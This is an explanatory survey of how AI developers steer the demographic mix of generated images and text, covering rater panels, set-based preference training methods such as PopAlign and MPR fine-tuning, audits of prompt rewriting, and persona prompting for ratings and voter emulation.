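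A developer can recruit more raters from the groups depicted, but that conflicts with proportional quotas. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right mix depends on what the raters are for. A panel meant to detect harm needs a wide range of people, including those an output could hurt, and proportional numbers matter less. Proportional numbers are the natural choice when the raters' task is to show what the public thinks.

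### The argument from legitimacy

Defenders of representative panels can reply that the panels have purposes besides fair outputs. Coyne describes a third role for raters, as a "mini-legislature" with some authority over the model. They have this authority because they are a random, representative group, not because they are right. On this view, a skewed output can be legitimate, just as an election result can be legitimate to people who voted for the losing side.

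This is a good reason to prefer a representative panel to the cheapest available raters, especially on questions where reasonable people disagree and there is no agreed standard. But a legitimate process can still produce unfair results, as when a properly elected parliament passes an unfair law. Majority rule is also easier to accept when the losers might win on other issues, but a small group with distinctive views may lose on nearly all of them.

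The developer must also let the panel decide. Removing raters who disagree with company staff would defeat the panel's purpose. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its raters' independence but keeps much of the control.

A more basic problem is that raters who compare individual outputs have not decided what share each group should have. A panel that never considered how many doctors should be women cannot have authorized a model that draws 5% of doctors as women. Coyne suggests that questions for a panel with authority should make clear how the developer will use the answers. A developer could therefore ask the panel directly what mix of people the model should draw when prompted for a doctor.

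## Training a model towards target group shares

A developer who has a target for group shares, whether from a panel or labour statistics, still has to train the model to meet it. The methods for this all change preference training so that the training signal depends on a set of outputs instead of a single output.

Replacing a man with a woman in a set of ten pictures of doctors makes the set more balanced if it starts with nine men and one woman, but less balanced if it starts with five of each. The value of a picture of a woman therefore depends on the rest of the set, which a reward model that scores pictures individually does not account for.

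Experiments in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) fit this reasoning. Rewarding an image model for single pictures left the mix of people it depicted about as skewed as before, while rewarding it for sets of pictures made the mix clearly more even.

### PopAlign

A method that prefers balanced sets needs some balanced sets to learn from, and ordinary sampling rarely produces one. In 100 pictures of engineers from Stable Diffusion XL, Li and colleagues found no women at all. For their method, PopAlign, they therefore built the sets as follows:

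1. ChatGPT wrote 300 prompts that named no gender or race, such as one about a botanist cataloguing plants.
2. Stable Diffusion XL drew 100 pictures for each plain prompt, and 10 for each version that named a group, such as "Asian male engineer".
3. A face detector and an attribute classifier removed pictures that did not clearly show the named group, such as astronauts in helmets.
4. Pictures from the group-specific prompts formed the winning set, and pictures from the plain prompt formed the losing set. Both sets got the plain prompt as their caption, so that the model would learn to draw the balanced mix without being told to.

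Li and colleagues first apply the Bradley–Terry model to whole sets, where the probability of a set is the product of its pictures' probabilities. Calculating this for every picture at once is expensive, so they derive a bound that splits the sets into single pictures. Training maximizes the average of

log σ( ± β × [ log(p(x)/p₀(x)) − μ ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and μ is the average log ratio in the batch. The sign is plus for a picture from a winning set and minus for one from a losing set.

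The final loss no longer depends on who else is in the set. It works because women are common among the winners and rare among the losers. Suppose half of the winning doctors are women but only 6% of the losing ones are. When a random winner and a random loser differ in gender, the winner is the woman 94% of the time. Under the formula for preference training, a penalty strength of 1 then moves a model from drawing 6% women to exactly 50%. A strength of 0.5 would overshoot to 94%, and a strength of 2 would reach only 20%. The loss does not stop training at equal shares, so the developer has to find a suitable penalty and stopping point. Li and colleagues found that a stronger penalty left more skew but gave better pictures.

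The result was tested on 100 new prompts, with 100 pictures for each. The discrepancy score is the straight-line distance between the model's group shares and equal shares. For gender, a score of 0.417 corresponds to a split of about 80/20, and 0.184 to about 63/37.

| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | Text–image agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 28.2 |
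| Plain fine-tuning on the winning pictures | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.3 |
| PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 31.5 |
| Ordinary DPO, then PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 31.4 |

PopAlign produced more balanced sets of pictures than plain fine-tuning, and the pictures still matched their prompts. Human judges generally found its sets fairer than the original model's and about equal in quality. When a prompt named a group, PopAlign still drew that group 98.0% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the original model.

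Ordinary DPO reduced the gender discrepancy too, although it did not target group shares. The raters behind its training data may therefore have had some preference between pictures of men and women. Ordinary DPO barely changed the race discrepancy.

PopAlign's developers decided that balanced sets should win in the training data, without asking raters to choose between sets. The method therefore trains a model towards the developers' target rather than towards measured human preferences. Li and colleagues suggest that a human judge could build the winning sets by replacing one picture at a time and keeping each change that makes the set fairer. This could cover groups that classifiers miss, such as non-binary people, but the researchers did not try it because of the cost.

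### Multi-sample preference optimization

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, developed a similar method independently but kept each set together in the loss. Their version of DPO minimizes

−log σ( β × [ average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the winning set − the same average over the losing set ] )

With one output in each set, the method is ordinary DPO. Larger sets make each comparison more informative. For example, if a balanced set is preferred to one that is 94% male, comparing the whole sets always provides information about gender balance, but half of the random pairs drawn from the two sets show people of the same gender and so provide none.

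They also adapted IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever larger one. In a test where Llama 3 8B had to pick random integers, the original model strongly favoured 7. The set version of IPO gave a more even spread than ordinary IPO on 95% of prompts, and the set version of DPO beat ordinary DPO on 80%.

For images, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 occupations and tested it on ten others. Each winning set had six images covering two genders and three races, and the losing sets came from the original model. They measured balance with the Simpson index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared group shares. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

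| Training | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO on single pictures | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| DPO on sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

For gender, the original score corresponds to a split of about 94/6 and the best score to about 77/23. Most of the improvement came from the balanced training pictures, since plain fine-tuning and single-picture DPO achieved much of it too. Comparing whole sets added a little more, though ten occupations are too few to be sure how much.

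Wang and colleagues also found that set comparisons had no advantage in training a chatbot when the labels were reliable. That test measured answer quality, which a judge can assess one answer at a time, so it is weak evidence about group shares.

### A balanced preference loss

The methods above treat a balanced set as the preferred output. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to have no preference between groups. The paper uses VILA-U, a single model that both interprets and generates images. VILA-U generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as it writes text, and a decoder turns the tokens into the image.

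They first looked for the source of the skew. When a prompt named no demographic group, the tokens VILA-U generated were most similar to those for the same prompt with the dominant group added, as if "firefighter" meant "male firefighter". The skew was therefore present before the decoder turned the tokens into an image, so they trained the part of the model that generates the tokens.

Another image model, FLUX.1-dev, drew the training pictures from prompts that named a gender or race. After ordinary fine-tuning on these pictures, a second stage used the balanced preference loss. The odds of a picture with probability p are p/(1 − p). If R is the odds of a picture from one group divided by the odds of a picture from another, the loss is

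log( 1 + [ R/(1 + R) − 1/2 ]² )

When the two pictures are equally likely, R is 1 and the loss is 0. If one has three times the odds of the other, R/(1 + R) is 0.75 and the loss is about 0.06. For race, the program arranges the groups in a ring and adds up the losses between neighboring groups.

This loss compares individual pictures, but a group's share is the total probability of every picture that shows the group. A model could therefore give two training pictures the same probability and still generate far more pictures of men than of women.

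The researchers drew 160 pictures for each of 50 test prompts. Their bias score is the average difference between pairs of group shares, so 0 means equal shares. The maximum is 1 for two genders and 0.5 for four races.

| Target | Training | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original VILA-U | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gender | Plain fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Gender | Balanced preference loss | 0.25 | 0.50 |
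| Race | Plain fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Race | Balanced preference loss | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Both | Plain fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Both | Balanced preference loss | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The balanced loss did about as well as plain fine-tuning on the same pictures, and each scored better in some rows of the table. Both greatly reduced the bias they targeted. Training on gender alone did not reduce racial bias, which had little room to get worse because the original score was already near the maximum. The published 0.51 is slightly above the possible range, so small differences in the table mean little. Training on both attributes at once left about twice as much gender bias as training on gender alone.

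Other work gives clearer evidence that correcting one attribute can harm another. Jung and colleagues used UCE, a method that edits an image model directly, to balance gender. For pictures of chief executives, the edited model scored worse than the original on gender and race together.

### Fine-tuning on Multi-Group Proportional Representation

Jung and colleagues train a model to lower its MPR score, the largest gap between its outputs and the reference across a chosen class of functions. They encountered two difficulties. A reliable score needs many pictures, and generating new ones for every update takes too long. The function with the largest gap also keeps changing. Training may improve the gender balance until race has the largest gap, then improve the racial balance and lose the progress on gender.

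Their solution is to store both pictures and functions. Each update goes through these steps:

1. The model in training draws eight new pictures, and the original model draws eight for comparison.
2. The program adds the new pictures to a store that holds the latest 32.
3. It finds the function with the largest gap between the stored pictures and the reference, and adds it to a store of the latest 32 functions.
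4. It updates the model to reduce the sum of the gaps for all the stored functions.

A function that measures gender therefore stays in the loss for a while after race has become the larger problem. The stored pictures also reduce chance variation. The standard error of a share near one half is about 18 percentage points with eight pictures and 9 with 32. Even 32 pictures give a coarse measurement, and the older ones come from slightly earlier versions of the model.

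The full loss is

sum of the stored functions' gaps + λ × change in the pictures

The second term keeps the new pictures close to the original model's. It uses embeddings from CLIP and from DINO, another image model, and rises as the two sets of pictures become less similar. The developer must choose its weight, λ, carefully, because a picture kept very close to the original cannot easily show a different person. Across the weights Jung and colleagues tried, the MPR score ranged from 0.235 to 0.335, and the weight that gave the lowest score also gave the weakest agreement between picture and prompt.

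They applied the method to seven professions, including nurses, chefs and taxi drivers, and measured the results on the same seven. The reference was a photo collection balanced by gender, age and race.

| Method | MPR, gender | MPR, gender, age and race | Text–image agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
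| MPR fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

ITI-GEN is the best method to compare with MPR fine-tuning because both targeted all three attributes, while FairDiffusion targeted only gender. MPR fine-tuning had a lower score than ITI-GEN and changed text–image agreement less.

The results may not show that intersectional groups became balanced. The original model's gender score of 1.18 suggests that these scores come from linear functions, because a decision tree cannot give a gender score above 1 against a reference that is half women. Linear functions can give a good score even when some combinations of gender and race are missing. Two genders, two age groups and seven races also make 28 combinations, so there is only about one stored picture for each.

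### Rewards from counts

A simpler approach is to count the groups in each batch of pictures. *HoloFair* (2026) describes Fair-GRPO, which generates several pictures for one prompt, labels them with a classifier and rewards those from groups that are too rare. If a batch shows twelve men and four women, pictures of women get a positive reward and pictures of men a negative one. At eight of each, both rewards are zero. This is close to the reward that can reproduce any target, except that the program re-estimates the current shares during training. The method aims at equal shares but can use other targets.

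The reinforcement learning method in *Multi-Axis Max@K* scores sets of pictures by how well they cover the target groups. On prompts not used in training, its fairness score was between 0.18 and 0.26 higher than that of a count-based method, depending on which program labelled the pictures. As the sets grew, the score from CLIP, the model used to calculate the reward, kept rising, while the scores from two other labelling programs levelled off at about five pictures per set. Past that point, training may have been fitting CLIP's labels more than changing who appeared.

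### Matching a stated distribution in text

A language model gives each possible next token an explicit probability, which makes a more direct method possible. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, train the model to begin each answer with a steering token that sets the group, such as 0 for a man or 1 for a woman. They put this token at the start of each training answer and combine two losses.

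The first loss is the KL divergence between the target distribution and the model's probabilities for the steering tokens. If 21% of software developers are women, this loss pushes the probability of the token for women towards 0.21. It differs from the KL penalty, which measures distance from the starting model. The second loss, KTO, treats each training answer as desirable or undesirable and trains the model to write text that fits the steering token. When someone uses the model, the program samples a steering token from the model's probabilities, and the model continues from there.

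The idea builds on an earlier method from *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), which trains a model on the distribution of a group's opinions rather than on one target answer per question, as cultural fine-tuning does. On American opinions, the small model Pythia-2.8B diverged from the target by 0.07 with this method, compared with 0.12 after plain fine-tuning and 0.35 after DPO.

Jiang and colleagues tested four language models on questions about the gender, race or mood of workers in 39 British and American occupations. They used equal shares as a target for all three attributes and real workforce figures as a second target for gender. The table gives the average gap between a group's share and its target, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

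| Model | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | DPO | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.238 | 0.102 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.222 | 0.131 | 0.324 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.280 | 0.142 | 0.307 | 0.103 |

DPO left every model further from the targets than it was before training. With equal shares as the target, it made every occupation entirely male or entirely female. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to DPO's tendency to settle on a single best answer. This explanation fits the workforce targets, where men win 79% of the comparisons about software developers and a weak penalty turns this into near certainty. With equal targets, however, men and women win equally often and the formula predicts no change, so something else in the training probably caused the collapse to one gender.

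DPO improved the balance in Wang and colleagues' pictures because the losing pictures came from a skewed model. Jiang and colleagues instead chose the losing group at random from the remaining groups, so their comparisons did not correct for the model's skew.

The main test is easy because prompts such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" need only a one-word answer. In stories about a worker's day, steering tokens hardly affected the worker's gender. Qwen2.5 7B's average gap from equal shares for British occupations was 0.34 both before and after training. Either the tokens' probabilities no longer matched the target or the stories no longer followed the tokens, and measuring the two separately would show which happened. The method did change the mood of the stories, reducing the gap from 0.30 to 0.13 for the smaller Qwen model.

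### Requirements and failures

The methods need different information, and some need much more generation than others.

| Method | Target | Labels | Scale of training | Models tested for group shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopAlign | Equal shares, through balanced sets | Group named in the prompt, checked by a classifier | 750 updates on four graphics cards | Stable Diffusion XL |
| Multi-sample DPO | Equal shares, through balanced sets | Group of each winning picture | Six winning pictures for each of 40 occupations | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
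| Balanced preference loss | Equal shares | Group named in the prompt | 10,000 sets of six pictures, from 1,000 prompts | VILA-U |
| MPR fine-tuning | Any labelled reference collection | Classifier labels at every update | 10,000 updates with 16 new pictures each | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Steering tokens | Any stated shares for each prompt | Group of each training answer | Five passes over 1,400–2,500 answers | Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1–8 billion parameters |

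When a classifier supplies the labels during training, its errors shift the group shares that the model learns. Suppose it labels 80% of women and 10% of men as women. If it labels half of the people in the model's images as women, the actual share of women is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 57%. An audit with the same classifier would show an even split. The race classifier that Jung and colleagues used was right 77% of the time on real photographs, so their race results are less certain than their gender results. Checking the trained model with a different classifier, or by hand, would reveal much of this error.

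Training towards equal shares generalises to new prompts more easily than training towards workforce figures, because the same target applies to every job. But when Jiang and colleagues trained models on British occupations and tested them on American ones, the average gap from workforce figures was only 0.08 to 0.10, perhaps because the models had already learned roughly how common women are in each job. Plain fine-tuning did better than steering tokens on the new occupations in both Llama models when the target was equal shares.

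A model trained towards a target can also apply it to prompts where it doesn't fit. Li and colleagues note that a prompt for an American president in the 1800s should not produce a balanced set, and they left such prompts out of their tests. Their results therefore do not show whether PopAlign would apply a modern demographic mix to a German soldier in 1943, as Google's Gemini mistakenly did. Including historical prompts in training, each with its own target, might prevent this.

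Balanced training pictures can also teach a model stereotypes. In PopAlign, the winning pictures of Asian engineers are generated by the same model that is being trained. If those pictures all look alike, training makes them more common but no more varied. Unlike equalized generative treatment, none of these methods directly requires equal realism and variety for each group, so a developer would need to check portrayal separately or combine the method with something like min-max training.

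Most of the tested models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and FLUX.1-dev, which *Multi-Axis Max@K* used as a second test, dates from 2024. The methods need access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot try them on the commercial image generators whose skewed defaults Balestrio measured, although the companies that own those generators could.

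## Changing prompts to change who is represented

Anyone can change a prompt, whereas training a model towards a target requires access to its weights. Image services already rewrite their users' prompts, and researchers add descriptions of people to prompts so that a language model will answer for a group. Whether this improves representation depends on how the model responds to the added words.

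### How a service rewrites a prompt

When a user asks an image service for "a doctor", a language model might first expand the prompt to "a photo of a South Asian woman in a white coat, reading a chart in a bright hospital corridor". The image model then draws the longer version. Its tendency to draw men has little effect, because the language model has already specified the gender. If half of the rewritten prompts specify a woman, about half of the doctors will be women.

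OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people when it rewrote prompts. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* quotes the instructions, which told ChatGPT to state the descent and gender of every person.

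OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning and carry its own biases. In one early failure, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a scene of tiny potato kings. In another example, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the scenery as well as his ethnicity.

Instructions for rewriting prompts can also add skew unintentionally. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four image models that use a language model to interpret prompts with four that do not. The first four produced more skewed pictures, but the models differ in many other ways. Better evidence is that removing the language model's built-in instructions for interpreting prompts weakened the gender associations in the numerical version of the prompt that the image generator receives.

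Park and colleagues propose FairPro, in which the language model writes a new instruction for each prompt to vary only the attributes the user left open. "A female data engineer" stays female, but her age and ethnicity can vary. FairPro reduced demographic skew, and Qwen-Image's score for following complex prompts barely changed, from 0.877 to 0.874. FairPro added 5% to the computation for Qwen-Image and 23% for another model, SANA1.5.

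Image generators can now do more with a prompt before they produce an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can first search the web and reason about a basic prompt.

### The WORLDVIEW audit

Most audits look only at the finished images, so they cannot separate the effect of prompt rewriting from that of the image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines the rewritten prompts themselves. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room". Each appears once in English with no country named and once for each of 31 pairings of a language and a place, which makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

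They sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. These are some of the details that rewriting added:

| System | Original prompt | Details in the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | "a couple" | A man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset |
| DALL-E 3 | "a family" | An East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children |
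| GPT Image 1.5 | "a lawyer in Finland" | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| DALL-E 3 | "an opposition politician in Australia" | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |
| DALL-E 3 | "a person doing sports in Egypt" | The Nile and the pyramids |

Urman and colleagues compared embeddings of the rewritten prompts to find out which places the rewriting treats as normal. They measured the distance between each version that named a place and the version that named none, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The United States had the lowest average distance in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts about Finland reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Naming any place changes the text somewhat, but that applies to American prompts too.

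A second score measures flattening by averaging the share of added vocabulary that is distinctive of a place and the share of prompts for that place that contain at least one of its ten most distinctive words. For Swiss and Nordic settings, words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in 77–96% of the rewritten prompts, whatever the subject. Switzerland and Finland had the highest flattening scores, although the paper's abstract focuses on non-Western places. Stereotyped words were also common elsewhere, including "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico.

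The researchers then tested whether the rewriting causes stereotypes in the pictures. They gave the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, along with GPT Image's rewritten versions, to two open image models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. All other settings stayed the same. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

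With rewritten prompts, the average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2 Dev. The words "kangaroo" and "outback" became distinctive of the Australian pictures only after rewriting, as did "pub" and "cobblestone" for the British ones. India was a partial exception because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. Rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

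This is good evidence that rewriting alone can introduce stereotypes, but it does not show how much of the stereotyping in commercial pictures comes from rewriting. In the three commercial systems, only 33–46% of the terms that distinguished the pictures of a place also distinguished its rewritten prompts. The researchers chose a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite prompts for GPT Image, and a larger one might do better. Rewritten prompts are also longer, and any extra detail can make pictures more distinctive. Adding equally detailed but culturally neutral text would control for this.

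Two of the audited systems are no longer current. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI would retire DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026 and that GPT Image 1.5 was no longer the default.

### Target-based prompting

A rewriting system can also state its aim openly. In Nizam and Davis's target-based prompting, the user declares a target, and the program writes a separate prompt, such as "a doctor who is Asian", for each group in it. The program then divides the pictures among these prompts and logs the target.

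If qᵢ is group i's target share and N is the number of pictures, the group gets about qᵢ × N pictures. One of their examples gives a target for doctors of 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. For 50 pictures:

| Group | qᵢ × 50 | Rounded down | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27.60 | 27 | 27 |
| Asian | 9.85 | 9 | 10 |
| Black | 2.90 | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 9.65 | 9 | 10 |

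Rounding down leaves three pictures unassigned, which go to the groups with the largest fractions. This rule works badly for small batches. A user who asks for one picture would always get a white doctor, because white doctors have the largest fraction. A service that draws pictures one at a time should pick the group at random, with probabilities equal to the target shares.

To check the result, Nizam and Davis compare the observed shares p with the target shares q:

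alignment error = sum over groups of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The people in the pictures were sorted into light, medium and dark skin tones, and the error measures how far the split is from one third each. A split of 60% light, 30% medium and 10% dark has an error of about 0.13, and a split of 46/33/21 has an error of about 0.03. The table gives the average error over 30 occupations.

| Image model | Original prompts | Target-based prompts |
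|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The improvement is clear, but its exact size is uncertain. In Realistic Vision's images of high-status jobs, the share of people with dark skin rose from under 2% to 30%. However, the published skin-tone shares for those jobs imply an original error of at least 0.23, while the published error is 0.179. The prompts also named racial groups, whereas the error measures skin tone, and equal numbers of each racial group need not give equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin.

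Other methods made the skew worse on the same model. EntiGen, which adds a fixed phrase about diversity to the prompt, had an average error of 0.378, nearly three times that of the original prompts. With EntiGen, 78% of the people shown in high-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data rarely mention light skin because it is the default, so the model responds strongly to "dark skin" and weakly to "light skin". Setting the number of pictures for each group reduces this problem, but it still depends on the model drawing the group named in each prompt.

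Prompts that ask for diversity without setting numbers often overshoot. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that prompts meant to reduce bias led DALL-E 3 to draw all chief executives and software engineers as women, and Grok-2 to draw few or no white people in several occupations.

A prompt can also produce variety that follows a stereotype. In *DebiasPI* (2025), prompts with lists of attributes led DALL-E 3 to draw 93 of 200 images as two panels showing a person before and after career success. In 14 of these 93 images, the person's skin tone differed between the panels and was always lighter after the success.

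### Persona prompting

Persona prompting adds a description to the prompt of the person whose answer the model should give. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether naming a group brings a model's judgments closer to that group's. This matters because developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to judge content.

In one study, 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. The texts already had 43,402 ratings on the same five-point scales, from 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education.

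Each model judged a text without a profile and then with profiles such as "Black" or "Black woman". The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five answers with the group's ratings, using the same alignment score as OpinionQA, where 1 is a perfect match. The effect of a profile is the score with it minus the score without it, both measured against the same group.

Without a profile in the prompt, the models were generally closest to white and college-educated raters. The average gap between their scores for white and Black raters was 0.089 for base models, which have had only pretraining, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The gap shrank when the researchers compared equal numbers of raters, so part of it reflects the smaller number of Black raters per text. Scores for men and women were nearly equal.

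Naming a group in the prompt affected base and tuned models differently. The study included base and tuned versions of 11 models, with each pair sharing the same pretraining. In the base versions, adding a profile that named a group improved the match with every racial, gender and educational group. In the tuned versions, it improved the match with white people and men but worsened it with women, Asian people and Black people. The match with Black people fell the most, by 0.033. Occhipinti and colleagues say this benefits majorities at the expense of minorities, but the match also improved for people with only a high-school education and worsened for those with graduate degrees.

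The harm was greatest for judgments of offensiveness, where naming the group lowered the match by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. The next table shows how far each group's average rating differed from the average for all raters, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Shift in tuned models | Shift in base models |
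|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |

Women found the comments no more offensive than average, but tuned models rated them as more offensive when told to answer as a woman, which looks like a stereotype. For Black raters, the shift was in the right direction but about 50% too large. The excess of 0.028 is too small to explain a loss of 0.074. The tuned models probably rated the comments as more offensive than Black raters did even before the profile raised their ratings.

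A profile can also bring a model's ratings closer to people's without reflecting the views of the group it describes. The models rated emails as less polite than people did, and most profiles raised the models' ratings, which improved the match on average. The Asian profile raised them too, even though Asian raters had found the emails less polite than average.

Comparing the base and tuned versions suggests that the unequal effects come from training after pretraining, but it cannot identify which stage, since the tuned versions may also have had preference training. The base models' probabilities were much more evenly spread, which could have inflated their scores, but their average gain grew from 0.014 to 0.032 when the researchers counted only the most likely answer. Tuned models scored 0.077 higher on average without a profile, so the base models' gain does not make them better judges.

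Larger models did not respond better to profiles, but none of the 23 models tested is among the strongest of late 2026. The study also used token probabilities, which usually match groups less well than percentages a model writes in its response.

### Emulating voters

Persona prompts can also stand in for voters, for example to estimate the preferences of people polls miss. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B profiles of real respondents to American election surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each profile stated the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models had to predict which of the two main presidential candidates each person had voted for.

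For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of the 5,141 votes correctly. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 points and Llama's by 1.4. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by about 14 points, but were within 1 point for Black voters. The Native American figure is based on 89 people, and errors for racial groups varied between elections.

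Errors by gender were more consistent. For 2020, Claude's emulated men were 10.6 points too Republican and its emulated women were 3.5 points too Democratic, which widened the gender gap from about 5 points to about 20. Asking again did not help, because Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of voters.

Qi and colleagues then left one attribute out of the profile at a time. The table gives the largest error for any group defined by that attribute, in percentage points.

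| Attribute left out | Claude: with → without | Llama: with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 4.9 → 3.8 |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 6.3 → 7.2 |
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 13.6 → 12.4 |

Leaving gender out of the prompt helped both models, and leaving out education helped Claude. Leaving out race raised the average racial error by about 40% for both models, and Claude then underestimated Black voters' Democratic share by 18.5 points. None of these changes significantly reduced accuracy for individual voters. Including gender may hurt because ideology already captures much of the difference between men's and women's votes, and the model may count that difference twice when the prompt also includes gender.

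The correction is therefore to leave out the attributes that the model exaggerates and keep those it needs. Qi and colleagues have not yet tested removing several attributes at once. They also identified the harmful attributes by comparing predictions with actual votes, which a forecaster does not have before an election.

Instructing the model not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community was less reliable. Claude's largest racial error in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points because the instruction led it to represent Native American voters as even more Democratic. Llama's fell from 16.9 to 11.4, but the change was not statistically significant.

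### Disclosure, context and stereotypes

Target-based prompting adds only 300–500 milliseconds for each new prompt and works on commercial generators whose weights are secret. Prompting is also easy to reverse, because a developer who finds a mistake in an instruction can correct it without retraining the model.

Urman and colleagues note that users of image generators typically cannot turn off prompt rewriting, and that they can see the rewritten prompt through programming interfaces but not on the services' websites. Around March 2026, xAI stopped returning it through its programming interface too, so the audit excluded its system. Returning the rewritten prompt with every picture would let users remove unwanted details and help auditors find the source of a skew.

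Disclosing an instruction does not make it suitable for every prompt. A fixed instruction to vary everyone's descent and gender applies equally to a doctor and to a German soldier in 1943, even though varying the soldiers can make the image historically inaccurate. Google's Gemini made this kind of mistake in February 2024. FairPro and target-based prompting can treat the two prompts differently, but they rely on a language model to determine what fits. That can also produce errors, as when a language model put the koala beside the Australian politician.

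Researchers can see every word that a persona adds to a prompt, but those words can still move the model's answers away from those of the group they name. Comparing the model's answers with some real answers from that group would reveal this. Without real answers, researchers cannot tell whether the persona has made the model more accurate or merely more stereotyped.
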